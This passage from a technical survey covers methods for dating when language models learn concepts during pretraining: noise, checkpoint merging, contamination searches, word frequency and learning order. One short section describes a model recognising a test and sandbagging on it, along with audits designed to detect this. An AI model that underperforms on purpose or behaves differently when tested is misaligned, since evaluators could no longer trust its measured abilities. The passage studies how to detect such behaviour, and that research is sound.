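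This is decent evidence that the ratio helps developers choose between datasets. It doesn't validate an acquisition date, because the ratio measures how well a benchmark separates finished models. The two Pythia models tested on the cabinet items both reached 100%, so the signal between them is zero, even though a curve that rises from 50% to 100% is excellent for dating. A benchmark could also separate models well without testing the intended concept. And noise measured over the last checkpoints may be lower than the noise at the time of learning, because developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training.

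The study tested three remedies:

| Remedy | Result | Risk for dating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the subtasks with the highest ratios | With 16 MMLU subjects, correct decisions rose by 2.6 points | The remaining items may no longer cover the concept |
| Average the scores of the last few checkpoints | For the average of 30 benchmarks, correct decisions rose from 68.9% to 71.3% | A sudden rise spreads over several checkpoints |
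| Replace accuracy with bits per byte | GSM8K's ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0, and correct decisions rose on 90% of benchmarks | The score ignores the wrong answers |

Choosing subtasks by their ratio may also reveal bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects where earlier researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. A library's builder could check the questions when a concept's ratio is low, but shouldn't drop the concept just because its curve is noisy.

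Averaging scores is the riskiest remedy when dating a concept, because it can make the date too late. Replacing each score on the invented curve with the average of itself and the previous two gives 0.58, 0.72 and 0.86 at steps 256, 512 and 1,000. The 80% rule then puts the date between steps 512 and 1,000, one interval too late.

Adding more items is a safer first remedy. After a similar analysis for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced their 1,000-item samples with full benchmarks where they could. They also kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's inputs or outputs, but left it out of the coding average because its noise would have dominated it.

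Corrêa and colleagues define "signal-to-noise ratio" differently, as a benchmark's average score divided by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation covers the whole training run, this ratio penalises learning. The invented curve has a ratio of about 3.4, while a model that stayed near 50% with a standard deviation of one point would have a ratio of 50. Their rank correlation between score and training step is a better check for a learning curve. It is 1 for the invented curve and above 0.8 for several exam benchmarks whose ratios are below 10.

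### Merging checkpoints

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, average the weights of recent checkpoints instead of their scores. At checkpoint $T$, they test a merged model with the weights

$$\hat{\theta}_T = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \theta_{T-i},$$

where $\theta_{T-i}$ is the set of weights saved $i$ checkpoints earlier. Training itself continues from the unmerged weights.

Kendall's $\tau$ measures how steadily scores rise during training. It is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and about 0 if the order is random. With checkpoints saved every 12.5 billion tokens, merging four at a time raised $\tau$ from 0.24 to 0.75 on RACE and from 0.22 to 0.70 on CMATH, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems. On MMLU it fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.20. Merging more checkpoints didn't always help, and with 12 at a time $\tau$ on CMATH was back down to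 0.25.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the overlap between windows. With $N = 4$, neighbouring merged models share three of their four checkpoints, so their scores should be more alike. How much noise merging removes depends on how similar the errors in the checkpoints are. If those errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, merging multiplies their variance by

$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\bar{\rho}}{N}.$$

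Averaging four checkpoints reduces the error variance to 0.25 of a single checkpoint's if the errors are independent, but only to about 0.63 if their correlation is 0.5. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that checkpoints billions of tokens apart are almost independent. That argument is much weaker for Pythia's first checkpoints, which are only a few steps apart.

It isn't clear whether merging checkpoints would blur a sudden change. The *MaP* paper argues that merging avoids the delay caused by averaging scores, and reports that a merged model can score higher than any checkpoint in its window. But the experiments follow whole benchmarks, so they don't test the method on a concept whose sudden onset is already known.

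Merging checkpoints could make a date too late or too early. Suppose the margin on an item depended linearly on the weights, and four checkpoints had margins of -0.5, -0.5, -0.5 and 1. The last checkpoint gets the item right, but the merged model has a margin of -0.125 and gets it wrong, so the date would be too late. Merging can also act like lowering the learning rate, which might let a merged model express a concept before any saved checkpoint does. The date would then be too early, and it would be for a model that never existed during training.

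The width of the window also matters. Four checkpoints at 12.5-billion-token intervals span 37.5 billion tokens, or about 18,000 Pythia steps, so one window would contain all the early learning described above. Averaging Pythia's early weights may not produce a working model, because the hidden states are still changing quickly. It seems safer to date a concept from unmerged checkpoints and use merging only later, for example to check the level at which the curve settles.

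### Repeated sampling

Written answers add another source of noise, because a model that chooses words at random can be right once and wrong the next time. *MaP* combines merging with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $k = 16$, $\tau$ rose from 0.55 to 0.72 on GSM8K and from 0.61 to 0.81 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. On CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, it fell from 0.91 to 0.30 with only $k = 4$. Guessing explains the drop well, because four random guesses include the right answer 68% of the time when a question has four options. With two options the figure is 94%, so pass@$k$ would be useless for questions that ask a model to choose between "is" and "are".

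Pass@$k$ also changes what the date means. If all questions are equally hard, a checkpoint reaches 80% on pass@16 when only about 10% of its answers are right. By the ordinary 80% rule, that checkpoint might still be far from having learned the concept.

Pass@16 scores for single questions aren't always less noisy than scores from one answer, either. Wang, Tian and colleagues collected 16 answers per question, so pass@16 gives each question a single pass or fail. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, the variance of that result is about 0.25, compared with 0.05 for a single answer. Averaging the 16 results would reduce the variance to about 0.003 without changing what the score measures. In their experiments, that average gave a higher $\tau$ than a single most-likely answer on three of four benchmarks, but pass@16 gave the highest on all four, perhaps because it rose more clearly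 as training went on.

The combined method also needs more evidence. For a billion-parameter model on the programming test HumanEval, $\tau$ rose from 0.13 (95% confidence interval -0.31 to 0.57) to 0.49 (0 to 0.89), but the intervals overlap.

### Variation between seeds

Even if all of these checks succeed, the date may be specific to one training run. *PolyPythias* added 45 runs, bringing the total to ten for each of five model sizes. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and how documents are packed into training sequences, so comparing the runs shows how much results vary overall but not how much of the variation comes from each cause.

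Heineman and colleagues separated the effects of starting weights and data order by training ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, each with one billion parameters. Benchmarks that varied more between those runs also tended to vary more over the last checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A researcher with only one run can therefore use its late checkpoints as a rough guide to which concepts will vary most between seeds, though they don't directly measure how much an acquisition date would vary.

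In *PolyPythias*, accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 across sizes and seeds. The checkpoints tested around that time were steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000, so two runs that began improving at steps 550 and 950 would appear to have started at the same time.

Runs with similar average scores can also disagree on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. Two runs could therefore have the same acquisition date for a concept but answer different questions correctly.

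Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. A researcher with only one run should at least check its loss for such spikes before treating its dates as typical.

Even ten seeds give only a rough range for the date when a concept is learned. If all the runs come from the same process and no dates tie, the date from an eleventh run has a 9 in 11 chance (82%) of falling between the earliest and latest of the first ten. With three seeds, the chance that a fourth date falls within their range is 50%.

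### Reporting a date and estimating the cost

A researcher can report these uncertainties with the following procedure:

1. Choose the score, the dating rule and any threshold before looking at the curves. For a two-choice concept, a reasonable default is 80%, held for two checkpoints.
2. Store every item's margin at every checkpoint, so that other rules are easy to try later.
3. Give the date as the interval between the last checkpoint before the crossing and the first one after it, in steps and tokens.
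4. Draw new sets of items 1,000 times, keeping related items together, and report how often the date stays in the same interval.
5. Remove the checkpoint that first passed and apply the rule again. If the date moves by more than one interval, a single unusual checkpoint may have determined it.
6. Repeat the procedure for every available seed, and report the median date and the full range. Count the runs that never reach the threshold, because leaving them out makes learning look earlier.
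7. Report a second rule, such as half the rise above chance, alongside the first.

An invented report could read: "The model first reached 80% on 200 agreement items between steps 256 and 512 (0.54 to 1.07 billion tokens) and stayed above 80% at the next checkpoint. The interval was the same in 99% of item draws. Across ten seeds, it ranged from steps 128–256 to steps 512–1,000." Reporting the three sources of uncertainty separately is more useful than giving a single error bar, because it shows whether to add items, checkpoints or seeds.

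The computation for short answers is fairly cheap. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total is roughly

$$2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens per item} \times \text{items} \times \text{checkpoints} \times \text{seeds}.$$

Running a library of 10,000 items with 20 tokens each on all 154 checkpoints of ten models with 410 million parameters would take about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or about 42 minutes on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second. Training one of those models took roughly 3,000 times as much computation.

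Downloading the checkpoints could take longer than the computation. At two bytes per parameter, the 1,540 checkpoints take up about 1.3 TB, which would take about three and a half hours to download at 100 MB per second. Testing 27 checkpoints per run first would cut both the downloads and the computation by about 82%, and the researcher could then test more checkpoints only in the intervals where scores changed.

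Sixteen long written answers, at 500 tokens each, require processing about 400 times as many tokens as one 20-token item. Under the price assumptions in *MaP*, sixteen answers to a question cost about 11.5 times as much as one, rather than 16 times, because the model can reuse its work on the prompt. Probes that predict success from the question alone can lower this cost, but their predicted averages would need checking against real answers near the proposed date.

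## Testing whether a curve reflects the concept

Suppose a model's score on the cabinet items passes 80% between steps 256 and 512 in all ten seeds. That is about as firm a date as this method can give, but the rise could have a cause other than learning number agreement. Some of the items may have appeared in the training data just before step 512. The nouns may not have appeared often enough until then, or the model may have learned another ability that the items require.

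### Items in the training data

If a model is trained on an item and its answer between two checkpoints, its score on that item can rise even if it has learned nothing about the concept. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They took intermediate checkpoints of Ai2's earlier OLMo models, inserted every question from four benchmarks into the training text four times, and then continued training on ordinary text. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy immediately rose by 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 more steps, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

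On a learning curve, this would look like a jump followed by a decline. But in the same study, small models overfitted most to questions whose repeats were spread evenly across training. Those repeats could produce a gradual rise that looks just like learning, so the researcher has to search the training data for them as well as look at the curve.

Where the data order is public, the search can go step by step:

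1. Rebuild the order in which the model read its training text, and label each sequence with its step.
2. Search for each item with its answer, and then for the shortest phrase that gives the answer away, such as "keys to the cabinet are".
3. Record the step of every match.
4. At each checkpoint, separate the items the model has already met from those it hasn't.
5. Plot a curve for each group.

Public tools do part of this work. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses Infini-gram, a search index that can count the exact copies of a phrase in the pretraining data of Pythia or OLMo 2 in about 30 milliseconds. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes similar search software that researchers can combine with tools for inspecting and editing a training set. But a count over the whole corpus doesn't show when the model read the phrase. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*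 (2025) describes an index of Pythia's data that records the training step of each match, for phrases of up to eight tokens. The index covers only 18.75% of the phrases up to step 100,000, so the model may have read a phrase even if the index has no match for it.

Exact search also misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks. For a minority of the sentences in "Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded", the number of matches fell to about a tenth once the search string was longer than about 25 words, and one sentence had no matches once the string reached ten words. Short phrases are therefore safer to search for, although more of their matches will be irrelevant. The same study starts every batch of searches with a sentence known to be in the data, an easy way to catch a broken search. Its index for OLMo 2 leaves out the data from the short final stage of training.

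Paraphrases are harder to find because phrase-matching filters don't catch them. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level on a benchmark after training on reworded test questions.

For factual concepts, the researcher also has to decide what counts as overlap. A model can hardly learn the capital of a small country without reading it somewhere, so overlap is a problem only if the model has read the test question itself.

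If the data order isn't public, a benchmark's release date can help test for leakage. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models that other researchers had trained on web pages from different years, from 2017 to 2024. Copies of a benchmark can't appear on the web before its release, so leakage should make its correct answers more probable in models trained on later pages. They found no such change. They also searched a sample of 55 billion tokens for text that overlapped with the benchmark items. Only 2% to 3% of the items in the groups they compared shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 words or tokens) with the sample, mostly through source pages such as WikiHow. They acknowledge that a sample this sparse can't rule out leakage.

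### Comparing exposed and unexposed items

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) compared the two groups directly. They trained a 60-million-parameter model from three seeds on about 200 million tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. From each BLiMP pair, they took the shortest phrases that show the grammatical contrast, such as "Paula references" and "Paula reference". They called an item exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

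| BLiMP set | Exposed items | Unexposed items | Extra steps for unexposed items to reach 80%, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, never reached |
| Irregular past participles | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
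| "There is soon to be…" | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

In these runs, 500 steps is about 50 million tokens. To test whether chance could explain the delays, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the items into groups of the same sizes, 1,000 times for each set and seed. In five of the six sets, the real delay was significantly longer than the random ones in at least two seeds. A curve made mostly from exposed items would therefore make the ability to handle new phrases seem to appear earlier than it does.

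The random groups don't rule out word frequency, though. A phrase that appears in only 200 million tokens is probably a common one, and the model may do well on it because it knows the words. The split also ignores when a phrase first appeared, so an item counted as exposed at step 300 even if its phrase didn't appear until step 1,900. The study also excluded four sets in which the unexposed items never reached 80%, so the table leaves out any delay that lasted beyond the end of training.

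A fairer comparison would use items that appear later in training. At step 1,000, for example, the researcher could compare phrases that have already appeared with equally common phrases that first appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, provide a formula for such comparisons, which economists call difference-in-differences. If $\bar{Y}_c$ is a group's average score at checkpoint $c$, and the model reads the exposed items just after checkpoint $b$, then

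$$\text{effect} = \left(\bar{Y}_c - \bar{Y}_b\right)_{\text{exposed}} - \left(\bar{Y}_c - \bar{Y}_b\right)_{\text{unexposed}}.$$

Suppose the average margin rises from 0.2 to 1.4 on exposed items and from 0.1 to 0.9 on unexposed ones. The estimated effect of reading the items is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and the other 0.8 is improvement the model would have made anyway.

The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have improved equally without the exposure. Researchers can check whether the groups improved in parallel at earlier checkpoints, but a common phrase and a rare one could still diverge later. The choice of score also matters, because groups whose margins rise in parallel may not have parallel accuracy curves.

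Lesci and colleagues applied the formula to passages from Pythia's training data, grouped by the 1,000-step interval in which they were used. The effect of training on a passage was usually clear at the next checkpoint, but for many groups it was no longer detectable by the end of the first pass through the data. Passages used near the end had the strongest remaining effects, and larger models retained more. Biderman and colleagues had concluded that training order made little difference to memorisation in Pythia. The results may differ because Biderman and colleagues counted passages that a model could reproduce exactly, whereas Lesci and colleagues measured probabilities.

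Random assignment makes the comparison stronger. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the billion-parameter OLMo 2. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The control was Ai2's own run, which used the same data apart from the inserted documents.

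Training once on a document the model hadn't seen before raised the average log-probability by 0.022 nats per token relative to the document's partner. But scientific papers that the researchers never inserted also gained 0.042 nats, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. The effect of insertion for papers was 0.023 nats, so nearly two-thirds of the rise on inserted papers probably didn't come from training on those particular papers. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through Ai2's full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

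They could rarely tell whether the model had trained on a particular document. Even with the control run, their planned test identified only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 13 matched pairs, however, they had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. Overlap is therefore easier to test for a whole concept than for each item. Their documents averaged about 5,000 tokens, so a library of 20-token items would presumably need far more pairs.

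### Rare words

A model can't match a verb to "keys" until it has learned that "keys" is plural. If one concept's items use common words and another's use rare ones, the model may appear to learn the second concept later even if both are equally hard. A sign of this is that items with common words improve first within a concept.

Su and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues (2024) as evidence that models learn facts through repeated exposure. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on English Wikipedia and recorded the training step at which each mention of a person, place or other entity appeared. They asked the models questions such as which television network a programme airs on. Accuracy followed the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer more closely than the number that mention the subject or the number that mention the answer.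 For factual questions, a builder should therefore count how often the subject and answer occur together.

Such counts are hard to make by searching for names. "Buffalo" can be a city, a football team or an animal, and a passage about the team may refer to it only as "the team". The *LMEnt* index, which resolves these references, found more correct passages than name searches did for 66% to 80% of the entities tested.

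How often a fact appeared in training did not fully explain whether the model learned it. Gottesman and colleagues tested their billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and compared facts by how often they had appeared since the previous test. Across these intervals, the model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared in ten passages or fewer, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared in more than a thousand. It improved most on facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and on facts about religion between steps 60,000 and 80,000. Among frequent facts, it also did better on those whose subject and answer the text had named explicitly.

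The simplest control is matching, which pairs each word in one concept's items with an equally common word in the other's. Ideally, the frequency counts cover only text the model had been trained on by the checkpoint being tested. Matching can leave few usable words if one concept occurs mostly with rare vocabulary.

Regression keeps all the items. If $t_i$ is the acquisition date for the items that use word $i$, and $f_i$ is the word's frequency, the researcher can fit

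$$\ln t_i = \alpha_{\text{concept}} + \beta \ln f_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ captures how late each concept comes at a given frequency, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. If $\beta = -0.3$, words that are ten times rarer have dates about twice as late, since $10^{0.3} \approx 2$. A concept dated to step 1,000 might then be no harder than one dated to step 500. As with runs that never reach a threshold, the researcher should also count the words that get no date.

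Su and colleagues show how much such controls can matter. They divided benchmark items by how much the loss on each item and its answer varied between the eight yearly models. By the end of training, the six models they tested scored 7.3 points higher on the variable items than on the stable ones, on a scale where guessing is 0. Adjusting for the average loss on each item reduced the gap to 3.7 points, and adjusting for how well the yearly models answered reduced it to 1.4. Most of the original gap may therefore have been due to difficulty. But a control can remove part of a real difference if it partly measures the same thing.

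To test grammar, the builder can use invented words. After "The blickets near the cabinet", the answer should be "are", and models will have had little practice with the word "blickets". However, a tokenizer may split the word into odd pieces, so a failure could come from the unfamiliar tokens. Applying a rule to new words is also harder than applying it to familiar ones, so models may learn to do it later in training. Testing facts this way requires researchers to insert invented facts during training, as Chang and colleagues did, which isn't possible with existing checkpoints.

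Word frequency probably matters most for dates early in training. Muckatira and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ruzzetti and colleagues, who found that word popularity had only a small effect on grammatical tasks in fully trained models. In Muckatira and colleagues' own results, the gap between exposed and unexposed items also narrowed as training continued.

### Questions that need more than one ability

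A question can also require abilities that its label doesn't mention. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) is a method for finding such questions. One example, from the social stereotype benchmark BBQ, describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber. The question is about age bias, but the model also has to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence in the text.

The method uses multidimensional item response theory, which comes from research on human testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives the usual formula for the probability that model $m$ answers question $j$ correctly:

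$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a_j \cdot \theta_m + d_j).$$

Here $\theta_m$ is a list of the model's abilities, $a_j$ is how much each ability helps on this question, $d_j$ is how easy the question is, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The software estimates $\theta_m$, $a_j$ and $d_j$ from a table of right and wrong answers.

Ai2 analysed the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. Without being given these labels, the software found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. Both reappeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. The table shows how some benchmark scores correlate with the two dimensions.

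| Benchmark | Intended focus | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | -0.21 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | -0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | -0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | -0.06 |

The minus signs in the last column seem to reflect only the direction of the scale, since Ai2 says HarmBench's -0.90 fits that benchmark's purpose. BBQ scores depend strongly on reasoning and hardly at all on the safety dimension. WildJailbreak contains both kinds of question. Its harmful prompts are associated with safety, while its harmless ones, which test for needless refusals, are associated with reasoning.

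BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out results for individual questions, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark. So the dimensions do carry information about individual questions. But all the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) raises a more basic objection to such analyses. Researchers name the dimensions after finding them, so the data can't prove the names wrong. A library's builder could avoid this by writing down which abilities each question needs before fitting the statistical model.

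Comparing checkpoints is also a problem because the ability that limits performance can change during training. In this invented example, a model answers the question about the grandfather correctly only if it tracks who is who and relies on the evidence instead of a stereotype. The two are independent, so the probability of a correct answer is the product of their probabilities.

| Stage of training | Tracks who is who | Relies on the evidence | Answers correctly |
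|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The first rise comes entirely from tracking people, and the second mostly from relying on the evidence. A rule that dates the concept to when the score reaches half its final value would date it to the first rise, before the model had become any less biased. An analysis of finished models could miss this, because an ability they all have doesn't distinguish them. The formula above can't represent the example, because it lets enough of one ability make up for a lack of the other.

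*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses differential item functioning, a check from human testing that might help here. It compares models of the same estimated ability from two groups, and flags a question if one group is more likely to pass it. The groups could be early and late checkpoints. A flag wouldn't explain why the groups differ. The checkpoints should also come from several runs, because most abilities improve together within a single run.

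A simpler test is to add companion items, such as a question about the same grandfather text that only asks which person is older. If the companion curve and the main curve rise together, the date of the rise probably reflects when the model learned to keep track of people, rather than when it learned the concept. The companion items need to be similar to the main items in length and vocabulary, or they may be easier for other reasons.

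### The same concept in other settings

A model may also learn only a narrow version of a concept. Its curve then looks like a normal learning curve, so the problem can't be detected from the shape alone. Researchers can test for it by writing more question sets for the same concept, with different wording, subject matter or language, and finding when in training the model learns each set.

Muckatira and colleagues' data include such a comparison. Four of their BLiMP sets with regular nouns have counterparts with irregular nouns, where the model can't rely on a final "s". On items whose phrases weren't in the training text, peak accuracy was lower with irregular nouns in all four cases, by 5 to 36 percentage points. In the worst case, accuracy with irregular nouns peaked at 54%, barely above guessing, compared with 89% for regular nouns.

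New wording alone may not be enough to test whether a curve reflects the concept. "Benchmark Contamination" describes items that are new but follow a pattern so common in training text that a model can answer them without the intended reasoning. Changing the nouns in "The keys to the cabinet" would keep that pattern, but moving the subject elsewhere in the sentence would break it.

Results across languages are harder to interpret. Su and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shao and colleagues, which found that removing parallel bilingual documents from the training data impaired translation but largely preserved question answering and reasoning across languages. Translation items alone would therefore have exaggerated the loss of cross-lingual ability. Pythia's training text is almost all English, so the model might learn French agreement late only because it has read little French. To test whether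 the two languages share a representation, a researcher could train a linear probe on English items and test it on French ones.

A failure on the new set doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, because the new items may have rarer words or longer answers. The controls for frequency and companion abilities therefore need repeating for each set. If the sets still give different dates, reporting a range is more accurate than choosing one date.

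### Using the library to guide training

Muckatira and colleagues suggest that developers of large models could use curves like theirs to decide when to change the training data. This is a sensible use of a question library, but it changes what developers can conclude from the library about the resulting model. If they add text until the agreement score rises, the rise partly reflects how they chose the text.

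Picking the option with the highest score inflates that score, even when all the options are equally good. Suppose ten data mixtures would produce equally good models, and each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Rerunning the chosen mixture with a new seed would remove most of that error, but it wouldn't help if the mixture had improved the model on these particular items without improving its grasp of the concept.

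The builder can reserve part of the library before training starts and use it only for the final report. The reserved part should have its own templates and nouns, because the developers will have tuned the training data to those in the rest of the library. If the curve for the reserved items rises later or less than the curve for the items that guided training, the developers have probably fitted the data to the latter items. The reserved items become less independent each time developers base a decision on them, and publishing them allows other developers to train towards them. Records of which scores influenced which decisions would help readers judge how much independence the reserved items have lost.

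### Post-trained checkpoints that recognise a test

A checkpoint from pretraining continues the text it receives. Post-training teaches a model to respond to requests, and the model could also learn to respond differently when a request looks like a test. The curve might then bend where post-training begins, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

Most of the available evidence is about detecting the consequences. "Item Response Theory for AI Safety" tests an audit for sandbagging (scoring low on purpose). The audit looks for unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. At the chosen cutoff, it wrongly flagged 10% of 171 genuine models. It would be less useful on early checkpoints, because a model that guesses also fails easy questions and passes hard ones.

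A researcher can check more directly whether the model recognises the items as a test by rewriting them as ordinary requests. For subject-verb agreement, the researcher could ask the model to correct a letter that contains "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" and see whether it changes the verb. If a gap between results on the original and rewritten items appears only after post-training, the model may be recognising the test. The gap wouldn't prove this, because correcting a letter also requires editing skills. The model might also recognise the rewritten version as a test.

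## The order in which models learn

If a difficult answer format doubled the measured date of every concept in a library, the order of the concepts would stay the same. Order is also easier to compare across models than dates, because a thousand training steps cover far more text in some models than in others. Errors that affect concepts unevenly, such as those from rare words or long answers, can still change the order. But researchers can at least test whether many models learn concepts in roughly the same order.

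### Grammar before facts

In 2021, Liu and colleagues trained their own copy of RoBERTa for a million updates and tested about 62 checkpoints on five published sets of questions. For each test, they measured how many updates the model needed to reach 97% of its best score.

| Knowledge | What the test required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (linear probes) | Predict labels such as parts of speech | 97% of the improvement came in the first 20% of training |
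| Grammar (BLiMP) | Prefer the grammatical sentence | Most tests equally fast or faster, some slower |
| Facts | Give the right word as the top prediction | Most tests needed more than half of training |
| Common sense | In most tests, prefer the sensible sentence | Also slow, and some scores fluctuated or fell |
| Reasoning | Choose between two and five words | Many tests never learned |

RoBERTa never did better than guessing when comparing the sizes of objects. Its score on questions such as whether a chicken "always" or "never" has horns was highest before any training. Its score on antonyms rose quickly, fell for much of the first half of training and then began to rise again.

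The scoring may explain part of this order. On factual questions, the model had to score the answer above every other word in the vocabulary, whereas BLiMP only requires it to prefer the correct sentence in a pair. But most of the common-sense tests also compared sentences, and the model still learned them more slowly than grammar. The order generally held when the researchers trained on other kinds of text, although the text affected how fast the model learned and how well it performed by the end.

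"Early" here means early in a fairly short training run. The first 20% of RoBERTa's training covered about 25 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's main stage.

Evanson and colleagues tested whether the order depends on chance. They took the 64 tests that all 48 of their GPT-2 models learned and ranked them for each model by when it reached 90% of its final accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.74. When they shuffled one ranking in each pair, none of 1,000 attempts produced an average that high.

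This order mostly reflects when the models finished learning each kind of grammar. Scores on about 95% of the tests were already improving within the first 300 steps, so the models began learning harder grammar before they had mastered easy grammar.

The researchers also compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses, and 46 of the 48 models learned verb agreement in the matching types of English sentence in the same order. The researchers put the odds of this happening by chance at about 1 in $10^{36}$. That figure would be right if each model had picked an order at random, but all 48 shared a design and a training text, so they largely repeat a single result. An order picked at random would match the children's one time in six.

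Evanson and colleagues also point out that simple sentences are both more common and less complex than nested ones. Their models can't show which difference produced the order of learning.

### What later models changed

Research on later models showed what they learn before grammar. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) covers more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, from three architectures, including two that aren't transformers. The models' predictions first followed how common each word is, then how often it occurs after the previous word, and later how often it occurs after longer sequences. Word frequency, these sequence counts and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the predictions.

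This makes a shared order less surprising, because short sequences are more common than long ones in any English text. Models may still learn much else, since a rare concept barely affects either the 98% figure or the average loss.

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn the forms of words before their meanings. For word forms, they compared the probabilities of endings such as "books." and "book." after "I love". In Pythia, the probability of the correct endings began to rise by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By then, the models gave the correct form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect one. For meaning, they measured how closely a word's vector at each checkpoint matched its final vector. The similarity began to rise well after 1 billion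 tokens and levelled off only after 100 billion.

These are different kinds of measurement, so the comparison is weak evidence for the order. A word's vector can keep rotating long after the model has learned what the word means, just as the MultiBERT probes kept rotating when their scores had almost stopped changing. The early date for word forms is also doubtful, because it depends on the probability of the right ending rather than the margin. A fairer comparison would score both by the model's answers and date word forms by the margin.

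The models learned to pass the harder tests late, if at all. In one test, the model must find a word that links "print", "berry" and "bird" (the answer is "blue"), and even the fully trained models did poorly. In another, it must pick the three most different words from a list of ten. At the end of training, the models gave the ten best of the 120 possible answers about a twelfth of the total probability, which is what a model with no preference would give them.

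Newer models also seem to learn facts faster. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that OLMo acquired much of its factual knowledge early, mainly facts that appeared often in the training text. RoBERTa learned to solve few of the reasoning tests, but larger models do learn some multi-step arithmetic late in training.

### The same order in ten models

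The most detailed evidence comes from the suite of 91 tasks that Liu and colleagues published in April 2026. For each model, they recorded the first checkpoint that scored above 80% on each task. They then compared the order in which different models learned the tasks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 over all pairs of models.

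The models first learned to copy strings and work out simple pronouns. They then learned to change the case of letters, then to form plurals and "-ing" forms, and then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They learned multi-step arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composites last.

The order was similar even for models with quite different training data. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87, although Crystal's training included much more code. The lowest correlation, 0.64, was between the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and the 410-million-parameter Pythia.

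The researchers describe nine models, which make 36 pairs, but report 45 correlations. The extra nine come from a tenth model in their results, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Leaving it out raises the average only from 0.81 to 0.82, so this discrepancy is harmless. Their appendix uses the nine models and tries other rules:

| Rule for the date | Pairs | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
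| 80% correct | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| 50% correct | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80% correct, held for three checkpoints | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
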